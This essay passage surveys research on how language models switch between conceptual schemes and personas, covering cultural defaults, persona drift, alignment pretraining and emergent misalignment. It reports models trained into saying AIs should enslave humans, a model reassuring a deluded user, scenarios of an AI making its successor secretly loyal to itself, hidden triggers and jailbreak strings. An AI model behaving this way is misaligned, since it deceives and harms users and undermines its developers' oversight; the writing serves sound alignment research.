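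| Questionnaire | Highest steerability, over 50 answer orders | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal values | 0.68 | GPT-3.5, March 2023 |
| Cultural dimensions | 0.27 | a 66-billion-parameter version of LLaMA |
| Personality traits | 0.40 | GPT-3.5, June 2023 |

Several smaller or older models scored about zero on all three. GPT models trained on human feedback were generally more steerable, so post-training didn't simply fix one scheme in place.

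A high score here isn't strong evidence that a model holds a whole conceptual scheme. If a prompt describes someone who cares a great deal about power, a model can score high on power just by following the instruction. The unplanned shifts are hard to reconcile with a single fixed scheme, but they might be noise, since it would be odd for a scheme to change with C++ formatting.

### Are the answers schemes or noise?

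A large part of a model's apparent switching between schemes is noise. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the models' answers by more than 0.114, the typical difference between countries. A model can therefore seem to switch from one country's opinions to another's because the options are in a different order. They also found that prompts written to make a model represent a particular culture had erratic effects, even after optimisation.

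More recent models have the same problem. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) tested 12 models on questions used to place countries on a map of cultural values. In 49 of the 117 usable model-question pairs (42%), variation due to the measurement itself exceeded the differences between the models. But the models still clustered towards Western positions, so the measurements contained some signal.

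Checking whether answers change together is one way to tell a scheme from noise. If a prompt that makes a model value tradition more has switched its scheme, the model's answers about related values should change too, even though the prompt never mentions them. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) compared a bare questionnaire with prompts that supplied a personality. With the bare questionnaire, a model tended either to give nearly identical answers each time or to contradict itself on questions about the same value. Personality prompts made the answers more consistent, most of all when they anchored the character to one value. The researchers conclude that a model uses such an instruction as context for its answers about other values too. This supports the idea that a model can switch between schemes better than Kovač and colleagues' steerability scores do.

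Keeping many schemes apart throughout a conversation is harder. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) had 21 models play 60 of Tolkien's characters and 50 real people. After conversations on different topics, each model filled in a personal values questionnaire in character. If Gandalf values tradition more than another character after talking about chess, he should still do so after a joke, so the researchers measured how well the ranking of the characters on each value held when the topic changed. A correlation of 1 would mean the order never changed. The best model reached 0.43 for Tolkien's characters and 0.50 for the real people, and the correlations fell as conversations grew longer.

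Without a role, the models were steadier. The test measured whether a model ranked the ten values in the same order after each topic, and the best correlation was 0.84. Every model with post-training for instructions or chat did better than its base version. For example, LLaMA-2 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.17 as a base model and 0.47 as a chat model. These models are old, and the results may not show how well current ones play a role. But the comparison fits the idea that post-training makes one scheme the usual one and leaves the others available but less stable.

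Choosing the right character isn't enough either. *R²A* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) prompted a model to act as a professional who takes responsibility for results, which improved its work on some tasks and made it worse on others. The paper distinguishes selecting a suitable persona from carrying it out well, and a model can fail at either. For example, a model could use a kind doctor's scheme and still give advice that no kind doctor would give, because it doesn't know enough medicine.

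### People who switch

Kovač and colleagues contrast models with people, whose values are fairly stable. But some people switch between ways of interpreting the world. In *Multicultural Minds*, Hong, Morris and colleagues (2000) argued that a person can hold cultural knowledge without using it. Whether they use it depends partly on how accessible it is, which a symbol of the culture can increase.

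In one experiment, Hong Kong students who had grown up with both Chinese and Western influences looked at pictures associated with one culture or the other, then explained why one fish was swimming apart from a group. Earlier research had found that Americans tend to explain such scenes by something about the fish, for example that it is leading the others. Chinese participants more often pointed to its surroundings, for example that the others are chasing it. The Hong Kong students gave more explanations of the Chinese kind after seeing the Chinese pictures than after seeing the Western ones.

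In *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with slightly different materials and added a group they didn't expect to switch. Scores run from 1 to 5, and a higher score means more explanations in terms of the fish itself.

| Participants | After Chinese pictures | After landscapes | After American pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
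| 107 students in Hong Kong | 2.70 | 3.07 | 3.24 |
| 272 students in Mainland China | 2.96 | 3.20 | 3.33 |
| 258 Mainland adults born before 1978 | 2.89 | 2.93 | 3.00 |

The differences among the older adults were small enough to be due to chance. They had grown up before China opened its economy, with much less exposure to American culture, so they had less knowledge of it for the pictures to activate. The landscapes correspond to a prompt that names no scheme. After seeing them, both groups of students scored between the other two conditions.

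The study wasn't preregistered, so the researchers hadn't publicly fixed their analysis in advance. The effect in Hong Kong was also very large for eight pictures to have produced. Students who saw cultural pictures had to say which country each one stood for, so some may have guessed the study's purpose. Wang and colleagues expected Chinese pictures to make students more likely to describe themselves as changeable and contradictory, as people in East Asia tend to. The American pictures did so instead, perhaps because they reminded the students that they had two identities.

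People can also blend two schemes instead of switching between them. Wang and colleagues cite research by Martin and Shao on people raised in two cultures from early childhood, whose explanations did not change with the pictures. Martin and Shao suggest that early mixing gave these people one hybrid way of thinking, while people who met the second culture later kept the two apart. If so, whether people blend or switch depends on how the two cultures were mixed during learning. Pretraining mixes documents thoroughly, but each document usually keeps to one author's point of view, so it isn't obvious which group a model should resemble.

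### How many cues it takes

The Bayesian view of context allows a rough calculation of how easily a model leaves its default scheme. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose a model holds three schemes. Its default scheme starts with a weight of 0.95, another culture's scheme with 0.049, and a harmful one with 0.001. Each cue in the conversation multiplies the odds of the scheme it points to by 5. After n cues for scheme k,

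odds of k = 5ⁿ × wₖ / (1 − wₖ)

and the scheme's new weight is its odds divided by one plus its odds. The weights of the other schemes shrink in proportion.

| Cues, all for the same scheme | Weight of the other culture's scheme (default) | Weight of the harmful scheme (default) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% (95%) | 0.1% (95%) |
| 1 | 20% (79%) | 0.5% (95%) |
| 2 | 56% (44%) | 2.4% (93%) |
| 3 | 87% (13%) | 11% (85%) |
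| 4 | 97% (3%) | 38% (58%) |
| 5 | 99% (0.6%) | 76% (23%) |

The other culture's scheme overtakes the default after two cues, and the harmful one after five. The harmful scheme starts with 49 times less weight than the other culture's, but it needs only three more cues. Rarity gives little protection here because each cue multiplies the scheme's weight. If the harmful scheme were a thousand times rarer, at one in a million, it would need nine cues instead of five.

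A harmful scheme can also do damage long before it becomes more likely than the default. After three cues, the model would use it about one time in nine, and if the model's first reply came from that scheme, the reply would become another cue.

Post-training fits into the same calculation if each training example counts as a cue that the model carries into every conversation. Marks and colleagues discuss a strict version of this idea, in which further training only reweights hypotheses the model already had. They think this is somewhat too strong, since some features appear that the base model lacked. Real cues also vary in strength, and if later ones count for less, as in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, the calculation overestimates how quickly a long run of cues takes effect. The calculation also assumes that evidence for the default doesn't accumulate too. A firm system prompt, or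 a refusal earlier in the conversation, could cancel several cues.

### What the optimist now has to show

If a model can switch between many schemes, alignment by default can work as long as one of them is good, training selects it, and the model keeps using it. A good blend of the schemes is no longer needed. People's disagreements then matter less, because a model can learn the schemes of people who disagree without blending them.

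A model that can switch between many schemes probably has one close enough to a decent person's, since many decent people have written things down. But an AI also faces situations that no person has faced. Marks and colleagues list traits they would want in an AI that rarely appear in fiction, such as being comfortable with being switched off, having no lasting memory, and coordinating with many copies of itself. They suggest adding stories about such characters to the training data. They cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave better, and that adding descriptions of badly behaved ones made it behave worse. This is encouraging for developers, but an optimist about alignment by *default* can't count on it, because writing such stories is special alignment work.

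The feedback, the system prompt and the conversation all affect which scheme a model uses. When raters disagree, their feedback points to different schemes. If two groups of equal size label the same replies, their labels roughly cancel, and the character that fits them best may be one that neither group would recognise, such as someone who hedges everything.

Keeping the good scheme in use is hard because switching is often desirable. A user in Osaka and a user in Texas may reasonably want different advice about how to decline an invitation, and a novelist wants a convincing murderer. In their 2024 paper, Kovač and colleagues note that simulating varied populations requires a model to change its values with the context, whereas an assistant that has to withstand misuse might do better to keep the same values in every role. In the calculation above, cues were equally strong for every scheme,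 so any model that could reach the other culture's scheme in two cues could reach the harmful one in five. A developer who wants only the cultural switch would have to weaken the effect of cues for the harmful scheme, since making that scheme rarer adds only a few cues to the number needed to reach it.

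## Which scheme does a model use when the prompt names none?

The calculation of how many cues it takes to leave the default scheme gave that scheme a starting weight of 95% but left open whose scheme it was. Few people tell an assistant which scheme to use, so the default determines much of what they get. It includes assumptions about where the user lives and what people do there, as well as a character.

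### Whose customs a model assumes

Most pumpkins in Japan are green, and Japanese people learning English often say "green" when asked in English what colour a pumpkin is. GPT-4o makes the reverse mistake. It answers "orange" when the question is in Japanese, and "green" only if the question mentions Japan. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, measured how common such mistakes are. They gave seven models questions with two possible answers, one American and one from a country where people speak Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali. A question might ask for a common name "here" and offer George or Sergey. One version was in English and came after a sentence such as "I live in Russia", and the other was in Russian with no other hint about the country.

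Most models scored more than 10 percentage points higher when the prompt named the country. The widest gap was 68 points, for Aya-8b, a model built to be multilingual, on Bengali questions. Larger models had narrower gaps. Google's Gemma 2 had a gap of 35 points with 9 billion parameters and 22 points with 27 billion.

Part of the gap could come from the models' poor Bengali, since the comparison changes the language as well as the cue. But Veselovsky and colleagues also put a single word from the culture, such as the name of a local dish or currency, in front of the question. The gap then shrank dramatically for every model and language. The models knew the local answer, and adding one word got them to use it when asking the whole question in the language had not.

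That is odd if a model works out who is writing, as pretraining rewards it for doing, because most people who write in Turkish live in Turkey. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) explains part of the puzzle. It tests about 80 models on 13 places, comparing questions about local culture with culturally neutral questions, each in English and in the local language. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 15 points lower in the local language than in English on the neutral questions, but only 5 points lower on the cultural ones. Switching to the local language has then taken away 15 points of general ability and added back 10 points of cultural knowledge. The study found such an advantage in nearly all settings, though weaker command of the language often hid it. So language does shift a model towards local schemes, but not always far enough to change the answer.

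Veselovsky and colleagues found that naming the country in a request for short stories made a model's stories more alike and more stereotyped. They also found a direction inside Gemma 2 that moved its answers towards a local culture without any mention of the country, while keeping the variety. A direction they had computed from questions about people's names also worked on questions about cities. This resembles a simple embedding for a culture, which the model has but doesn't use unprompted.

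### Choosing the right custom and producing it

Two-option questions may make a model look better than it is, because one of the options describes the local custom. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) compared such questions with free answers. They built 9,261 scenarios from the Cultural Atlas, a reference work that describes customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the model has to say what the host should do with it. According to the Atlas, people in Indonesia usually put a gift aside to open later. Two other models judged whether each free answer fitted the documented custom, and they agreed with human judges about 86% of the time.

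| Model | Two options, no country named | Two options, country named | Free answer, no country named | Free answer, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 69.9% | 75.6% | 43.7% | 58.2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 77.8% | 83.7% | 40.4% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 75.9% | 87.3% | 51.9% | 74.5% |

The multiple-choice and free-answer scores aren't on the same scale, because guessing gets 50% with two options and the judges' figure leaves out answers that were only partly right. Even so, a model that picks the documented custom 84% of the time but writes it 63% of the time would look far better adapted in a multiple-choice test than it is in use. Naming the country also raised free-answer scores more, by 15 to 23 points, compared with 6 to 11 for multiple choice.

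When the prompt named no country, the free-form answers fitted the customs of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 points better than those of other countries. Naming the country cut this difference to between 7 and 9 points.

Arif and colleagues also measured how far naming a country moved each model's internal state just before it began to answer. In all three models, naming the United States moved it least. Countries that moved it further also gained more from being named, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. They conclude that a model with no country in its prompt already behaves as if the prompt had named the United States. But every prompt was in English, so some of this could be a sensible guess about who asks questions in English. The pumpkin example suggests that guessing isn't the whole explanation.

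### An average of everyone, or one group's scheme?

A country's customs are only one part of a conceptual scheme, and surveys of values allow a broader comparison. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models a questionnaire based on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's work, which places countries on six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and attitudes to authority. Each model filled it in 50 times. Luther and Brown turned the average answers into scores and, for each of six countries, added up the differences between the model's scores and the country's real scores.

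With no country in the prompt, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. Their total distances from it ranged from 52 points for DeepSeek V3.1 to 114 for Claude Opus 4. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were closest to Iran, and Mistral Large was not close to any of the six countries. The two models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were further from China than from any other country.

Luther and Brown then used the system prompt to name each country in turn, which brought seven of the eight models closer to the six countries overall. DeepSeek V3.1's combined distance fell about 24%, from 1,037 to 792. Llama 3.1 moved away from the named country in five of six cases. Even when the prompt named France, all eight models were closer to the United States than to France.

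These distances are rough. Ten of the 24 questions got nearly the same average answer for every model and country the researchers tried, so one or two questions account for most of the differences on each dimension. A model that always chose the middle option would also score near 50 on every dimension, and so look close to any country with middling scores. Khan and colleagues found that the order of the options can matter as much as the country, so the closeness to Iran may be an accident. And a comparison with six countries can't show whether a model is closer to the world average than to any of the six.

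Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) tested this directly in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. They used 144 opinion questions from the World Values Survey, which more than 1,000 people answered in each of 66 countries and regions. A model had to estimate what percentage of people would choose each option. Each country's score measures how closely the model's distribution matches that country's real answers, based on how much of the distribution would have to shift, and how far along the scale, to make the two identical. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

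They also scored the average of all the human answers against each country, which shows how well a model would do by always expressing the average opinion. DeepSeek-R1 came close to this baseline for the United States, did better than it for some developed countries, and did worse for most others, especially developing countries such as Myanmar, Egypt and Libya. It scored nearly as high for Chile (0.895) as for the United States (0.897), but the average human answer matched Chile even better than DeepSeek-R1 did, so a high score alone doesn't show that a model has learned much about Chileans.

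The default therefore doesn't look like an average of everyone alive. It could still be an average of everything written, since training weights people by how much they write. Suppose 80% of Americans hold some view and 30% of everyone else does. If Americans are 4% of the world's people, 32% of people hold the view (0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.30 = 0.32). If Americans wrote half of the training text, an average weighted by text would be 55% (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.55). Such an average would lean towards one group's scheme without being the same as it.

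The same model gives different answers once the prompt says where the user lives, which is evidence against a single fixed blend. Changing the language also changes the answers. Across the eight models, Liu and colleagues raised the average match with China from 0.812 to 0.837 by asking in Chinese, about as much as by telling the models in English to answer as a Chinese person. Doing both raised it to 0.859. The scheme these models use unprompted is better described as one among several, and it leans towards English-speaking countries.

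The default scheme isn't quite an American's either. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) placed the answers of a system called JEV on a scale from 0, for the answers it gave as American characters, to 1, for those it gave as Saudi characters. Without a character, its answers scored 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic, but they still differed from those it gave as either kind of character. Veselovsky and colleagues likewise found that adding the United States to an English prompt changed the models' answers. Both findings would fit a default that resembles a well-travelled English speaker with many American habits and no particular home.

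### Finding the Assistant among 275 characters

A model's default also includes a character, the Assistant. If the Assistant were an average of every character the model can play, it should sit in the middle of them. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports where it sits in three models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3.

The researchers listed 275 roles, from reviewer and consultant to ghost and leviathan. For each role, the model answered 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, under five system prompts. The researchers discarded answers in which the model didn't take on the role and averaged its internal activity over the rest. This gave each role a position inside the model. The model also answered these questions as itself, which gave the default a position.

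The researchers used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the roles varied most. The direction of greatest variation ran from fantastical characters to helpful professionals, and it ordered the roles almost identically in all three models (correlations above 0.92). The default lay within 3% of the professional end, but it was nearer the middle on the next nine directions. The Assistant Axis, which is the difference between the default's position and the average position of the roles, points in much the same direction as the direction of greatest variation.

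So the default is far from the characters' average on the dimension where they vary most, though fairly close to it on others. That average depends on which characters are listed, and would change with fewer supernatural characters and more ordinary professions. The default's nearest neighbours are roles such as generalist, interpreter and synthesizer. Its temperament also varies by model. Gemma's is calm and methodical, while Llama's is closer to diplomatic and supportive.

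Lu and colleagues then tested whether post-training had created this axis. They gave the base version of Gemma 2 the answers that the finished model had written, and the directions of greatest variation were nearly the same in both models. They also used the axes from two finished models to steer the base versions while those completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more therapists, consultants and people who described themselves as friendly or kind, and fewer people with a religious purpose. The base models already had a direction for helpful people, and post-training seems to have used it for the Assistant and linked it with being an AI. The experiment doesn't show that a base model would choose this character unprompted.

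### When the default drifts

Persona drift is a shift away from the Assistant during a conversation, often without the user intending it. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, and tracked the model's position on the axis for up to 15 turns. The model stayed near the Assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing. It moved far towards the other end when the user had emotional troubles or wanted to discuss whether AI is conscious.

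The user's latest message mattered most. Its content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's reply landed, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved since the previous one. That fits poorly with the earlier calculation, in which every cue adds to those before it. If a model's position depends this heavily on what the user has just said, it could also return quickly after moving away. In one test, Qwen played a dealer in insider information and gave unethical advice. After a run of ordinary how-to questions, its position went back to the Assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

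A model that drifts from the Assistant doesn't always return. In another conversation with Qwen, a simulated user became convinced that they were discovering a new theory of AI sentience together and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality." The further a model's first reply was from the Assistant, the more often it answered a harmful question in the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 across the models. The role also mattered. The demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, though both are about equally far from the Assistant.

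The researchers prevented much of this by keeping the model's position on the axis from falling below its usual value. This cut harmful answers to role-playing attacks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their scores on four tests of ability. The users in the drift experiments were simulated, and none of the three models was a leading one at the time.

*ContextEcho* (2026) reports drift in 23 models from 10 organisations over long coding sessions. Lu and colleagues' models had stayed steady through 15 turns of the same kind of work. Some models drifted much more than others, and neither a model's developer nor whether it was built for step-by-step reasoning predicted how much it drifted. The drift was mainly in the models' tone and how they described themselves. Summarising the session so far, which long-running assistants do to save space, didn't reliably undo the drift, but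 a single anchoring text largely restored the Assistant's usual manner.

### What the training text says about AIs

Suppose a developer prompts a base model with "You are an AI assistant" and then a moral choice. The model was trained on text about kind people, but also on a great deal of text about AIs, including stories in which they turn on their makers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how much this matters by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different text.

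Their test had 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the training text and described AIs in situations like those in the questions. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad option. The invented documents covered only the questions drawn from articles, so the questions drawn from textbooks test whether the effect spreads to situations the documents didn't cover.

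| Pretraining text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI lowered the 45% figure by 14 points, so the ordinary model wasn't only guessing, and part of its default came from what people have written about AIs. Still, 45% is close to chance with two options, and a model this small may not have followed every scenario.

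The effect persisted after post-training. The researchers gave all the models the same training for helpfulness and safety, then prompted them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model that had read ordinary text still chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read about well-behaved AIs. More surprisingly, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs ended up better behaved than the one that had read ordinary text. The researchers suggest that post-training may remove a behaviour more easily if the model learned it clearly early on.

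The result for ordinary text is the one that matters for alignment by default, and it was poor. The post-training data dealt mostly with misuse and offensive content, not with AIs that deceive their developers, so different post-training might have worked better.

### Tying the Assistant to a character

Describing good AIs leaves the model to infer how the Assistant should behave. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, instead put the Assistant's own voice into the pretraining text. They wrote a set of principles and had another model use them to comment, in the first person, on about 10% of the documents. The comments averaged 53 tokens, the short pieces of words that models process. Each comment began with a special marker that later introduced the Assistant's replies in post-training. Half of the annotated text was harmful, so the model often trained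 on the Assistant's reactions to such material.

The main models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. Some saw the comments throughout pretraining, some only near the end, and some never, and all then got the same post-training. Those that saw the comments throughout followed the principles best. On moral dilemmas that the training hadn't covered, they ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while all the other models ranked learning and creativity highest. Seeing the comments only near the end made models more resistant to jailbreaks but didn't change these priorities.

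Tice and colleagues found that adding their documents only in the last tenth of base training captured most of the benefit. Minder and colleagues found that the advantage of starting early on the dilemmas grew from about 4 points in a smaller model to 19 in their main one. The training text grew along with the model, and two sizes are too few to say what would happen in a commercial model. The two studies used different text and different tests, so their results don't strictly conflict.

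Their results also depended on what they call persona binding, the step in which post-training connects the Assistant to the character the model has already learned. When they replaced the post-training answers with ordinary ones that didn't match that character, the benefits shrank. Learning a good scheme is therefore not enough to make a model use it by default.

Post-training can also set how easily a prompt moves a model off its default. Arif and colleagues named a country in the prompt and added a false claim about its customs, such as that Indonesians open gifts immediately. The share of open-ended answers that matched the real custom fell to 18% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 43% for Qwen, lower than when the prompt gave no information. The knowledge was still there, since blocking the false sentence inside Llama restored the right answer in 89% of the cases it had got right from the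 country alone.

When the prompt credited the false custom to a guide to local customs, the models gave the real one in at most 8% of answers. When the user added that they doubted the false custom, Qwen gave the real one in 91%. Cues for the same scheme can therefore differ greatly in strength.

Arif and colleagues then trained the models on what people do in each country. This improved their answers when the prompt named only the country, but made them even less able to resist a false custom. When the training also included false customs and corrections, the models resisted in 85% to 92% of cases, and did about as well on countries left out of training. This training changed how the models weighed what a prompt said. It also made them 5 to 7 points less likely to follow a true custom, and the researchers warn that such a model could dismiss someone who describes a real custom of their own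 community.

### What does the selecting?

Training makes some schemes more likely than others, but it isn't obvious what inside the network determines which one it uses. Marks and colleagues describe three main views, which differ on whether the network has aims of its own.

On the operating system view, the network has no goals of its own. It runs the Assistant much as a computer runs a program, and all the goals belong to that character. Post-training changes what the Assistant is like. A looser version of the view allows small additions, such as a filter that keeps sexual content out of everything the network writes. If this view is right, a model that behaves well by default does so because the Assistant is a decent character, and we can predict its behaviour in new situations roughly as we would a decent person's.

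This could still go wrong if a prompt brings a different character into use or the network plays the Assistant badly. Researchers have found strings of near-gibberish that make some models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues doubt that the network models the Assistant as someone who obeys gibberish. They compare the effect to getting a story's author drunk, so that the character behaves in ways the author never intended.

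On the router view, post-training also builds a mechanism for choosing between characters, and the choice can serve a goal that no character has. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to keep users engaged. The network could learn to try different characters until one holds the user's attention. Each character might be sincere and have no wish to keep the user online, but the system as a whole would pursue that goal. Good default behaviour would then be weaker evidence of alignment, because one would also have to check which character appears for which users and topics. Someone could test this by asking the same question in conversations with a lonely user, a busy one and an angry one, and comparing the answers.

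Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be simple, with a goal that can be predicted from what post-training rewarded. It might also stop working in situations unlike those in training. The network would still be playing some character at every moment.

The shoggoth view is named after a fictional monster, which people in the field draw wearing a friendly mask. The mask stands for the Assistant, and the monster stands for a network with its own aims, which may be alien to people. The network could use the Assistant to pursue those aims, much as an actor who wanted a pay rise could have Hamlet call for higher wages on stage. It could also drop the Assistant altogether in an extreme situation. Good behaviour in ordinary conversation would be very weak evidence of how the model would act in such a situation, because a network with alien aims and one without them could behave identically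 until then.

Some evidence counts against strong versions of this view. Outside a conversation with a user, a post-trained model mostly continues text as a base model would, as when Claude Opus 4.6 treated a request for a poem about cats as part of a code file. If the network had strong aims of its own, we might expect them to show there too. Sometimes preferences do show, as in the coin flip that favoured the task Claude prefers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also never continued a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, even when the list appeared without a user or Assistant. These preferences could belong to the network itself, as in the shoggoth view, or leak from the Assistant, as in the operating system view, and Marks and colleagues think the observations do little to decide between the views.

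They have two reasons to expect the characters to supply most of a model's goals. First, post-training may mostly draw out abilities a model already has, though the evidence is mixed. In one study they cite, models struggled to learn codes that were rare in pretraining, while in another, small models seemed to gain new abilities from training on hard chess puzzles. Second, training tends to reuse what is available, as evolution made wings and flippers out of the same forelimb bones, so a network that can already simulate people with goals is less likely to develop goals separately. But networks trained from scratch have learned to play chess and Go extremely well with no human character to copy, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour without a persona.

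Finally, the network might simulate a whole story with the Assistant in it. In some stories, a helpful character slowly becomes corrupt, or carries out orders that someone planted in him without his knowledge. A network following such a plot could produce a helpful Assistant for a long time before the Assistant's behavior changed. Questioning the Assistant about its intentions wouldn't reveal this, because the character has no plan to change.

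## Are harmful schemes as easy to reach as good ones?

The earlier calculation assumed that a cue for a harmful scheme counts as much as a cue for any other. To find out whether that holds for real models, it helps to split reachability into three quantities that researchers can measure separately:

- Starting weight is how often a model uses a scheme when nothing in the prompt or in recent training points to it.
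- Cost is how many cues in a prompt, or how many training examples, it takes to bring the scheme into use.
- Persistence is how long the scheme stays in use after the cues stop, or how much contrary training it takes to dislodge it.

A scheme can have a low starting weight and still be easy to reach. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes models that behaved badly only when a trigger, such as a specific word, appeared in the user's message. Such a model looks harmless in ordinary tests, even though a single word can change its behaviour.

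### How often a harmful scheme appears unprompted

Betley and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, eight open-ended questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored the answers for harm and rated none as misaligned.

Finding no harmful answers doesn't prove that a harmful scheme has zero weight. If a researcher collected 800 answers and found none that were harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 3/800, or about 0.4%, at the 95% confidence level. A harmful scheme with a weight of 0.1%, as in the earlier calculation, would go undetected in such a test about 45% of the time.

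Safety training explains only part of the low rate. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request and never to refuse. On 44 prompts chosen to draw out bad behaviour, it scored 7% for misalignment. The bad answers came from a few narrow areas, such as dangerous replies to a vulnerable user, and the model showed no general malice. So training a model to be helpful seems to bring a fairly decent character with it, even when nobody trains the model to refuse. (On questions about an AI's loyalty to its developers, the starting weight can be much higher, as the small models in *Alignment Pretraining* showed.)

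The harmful characters most likely come from what people have written. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the features that make four open models behave badly, then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for the texts most closely connected with those features. They found recurring stories about villains and domination.

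A model's starting tendencies also affect where bad behaviour appears later. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on narrow sets of bad data, then compared their scores on each question with the pretrained model's. The correlation averaged about 0.3, so the pretrained scores accounted for roughly 9% of the variation. The model's internal activations on each question, recorded before the bad training, predicted 20% to 50% of it. But the same model went wrong on different questions after training on different data, so its starting tendencies can't be the whole explanation.

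Good schemes therefore start with much more weight than harmful ones, at least after post-training. In ordinary conversation the Assistant has nearly all the weight, and a broadly malicious character has so little that a few hundred questions wouldn't reliably detect it. Most of that advantage seems to come from post-training, and base models have much less of it.

### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

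*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) showed that a small amount of narrow training can bring out a broadly harmful scheme. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole the answer didn't mention. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. But it also told users that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave violent advice in response to harmless questions. On eight open-ended questions, its answers were misaligned 20% of the time, compared with 0% before fine-tuning.

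The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, and close to zero for weaker ones. Other researchers found that it rose with model size in two of the three model families they tested. All of these models are old now, but the trend counts against the expectation that alignment will improve without extra work as models grow. A more capable model may be better at working out what sort of character would write the training data, whether that character is good or bad.

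Other groups got misaligned answers at rates of up to 40% by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or careless advice about extreme sports instead of insecure code. Betley and colleagues also got the effect with numbers. They instructed GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue number sequences. Then they removed the instruction and fine-tuned a fresh copy on the 14,927 sequences, which often included numbers with ugly associations, such as 666. This copy gave misaligned answers, mostly when a question had the same format as the training data. The insecure-code models likewise behaved worse when they had to answer in the form of code. So the training seems to have tied the harmful scheme partly to a kind of context, as one would expect of a model that switches between schemes.

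Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong advice about any one of them produced broad misalignment, while correct advice didn't. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

Wang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. The model wrote its own answers, and a second model gave higher scores to inaccurate ones. A score carries much less information than a written example, yet misalignment still spread. They infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. In its reasoning, the model sometimes wrote that it was playing a "bad boy" character.

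In these reinforcement learning experiments, the helpful-only model became much more misaligned than the safety-trained one. When trained on written examples, the two had become about equally misaligned. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers. If so, a low starting weight for a harmful scheme also makes that scheme harder to reach, but only in some kinds of training.

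To explain why a model trained to write bad code becomes bad in general, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the general solution is easier for a network to learn than the narrow one, and more stable. They tried to get around this by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice under many different learning schedules, but no schedule produced a model that had learned the advice equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. Wentworth hoped that a preference for simple, ready-made concepts would lead a model from noisy ratings to real human values, but the same preference seems to lead a model trained on bad financial advice to take on a generally villainous character.

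### The features behind the change

To see what the bad training had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They had trained it on GPT-4o's pretraining data, so it described concepts that the model probably had before it became an assistant. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o and weakened it in the misaligned models. For ten of these features, strengthening produced misalignment and weakening reduced it.

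The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature. It was active in every misaligned model examined, and its activity could distinguish misaligned models from normal ones. In some cases, its activity indicated a problem before the models' answers to the test questions did.

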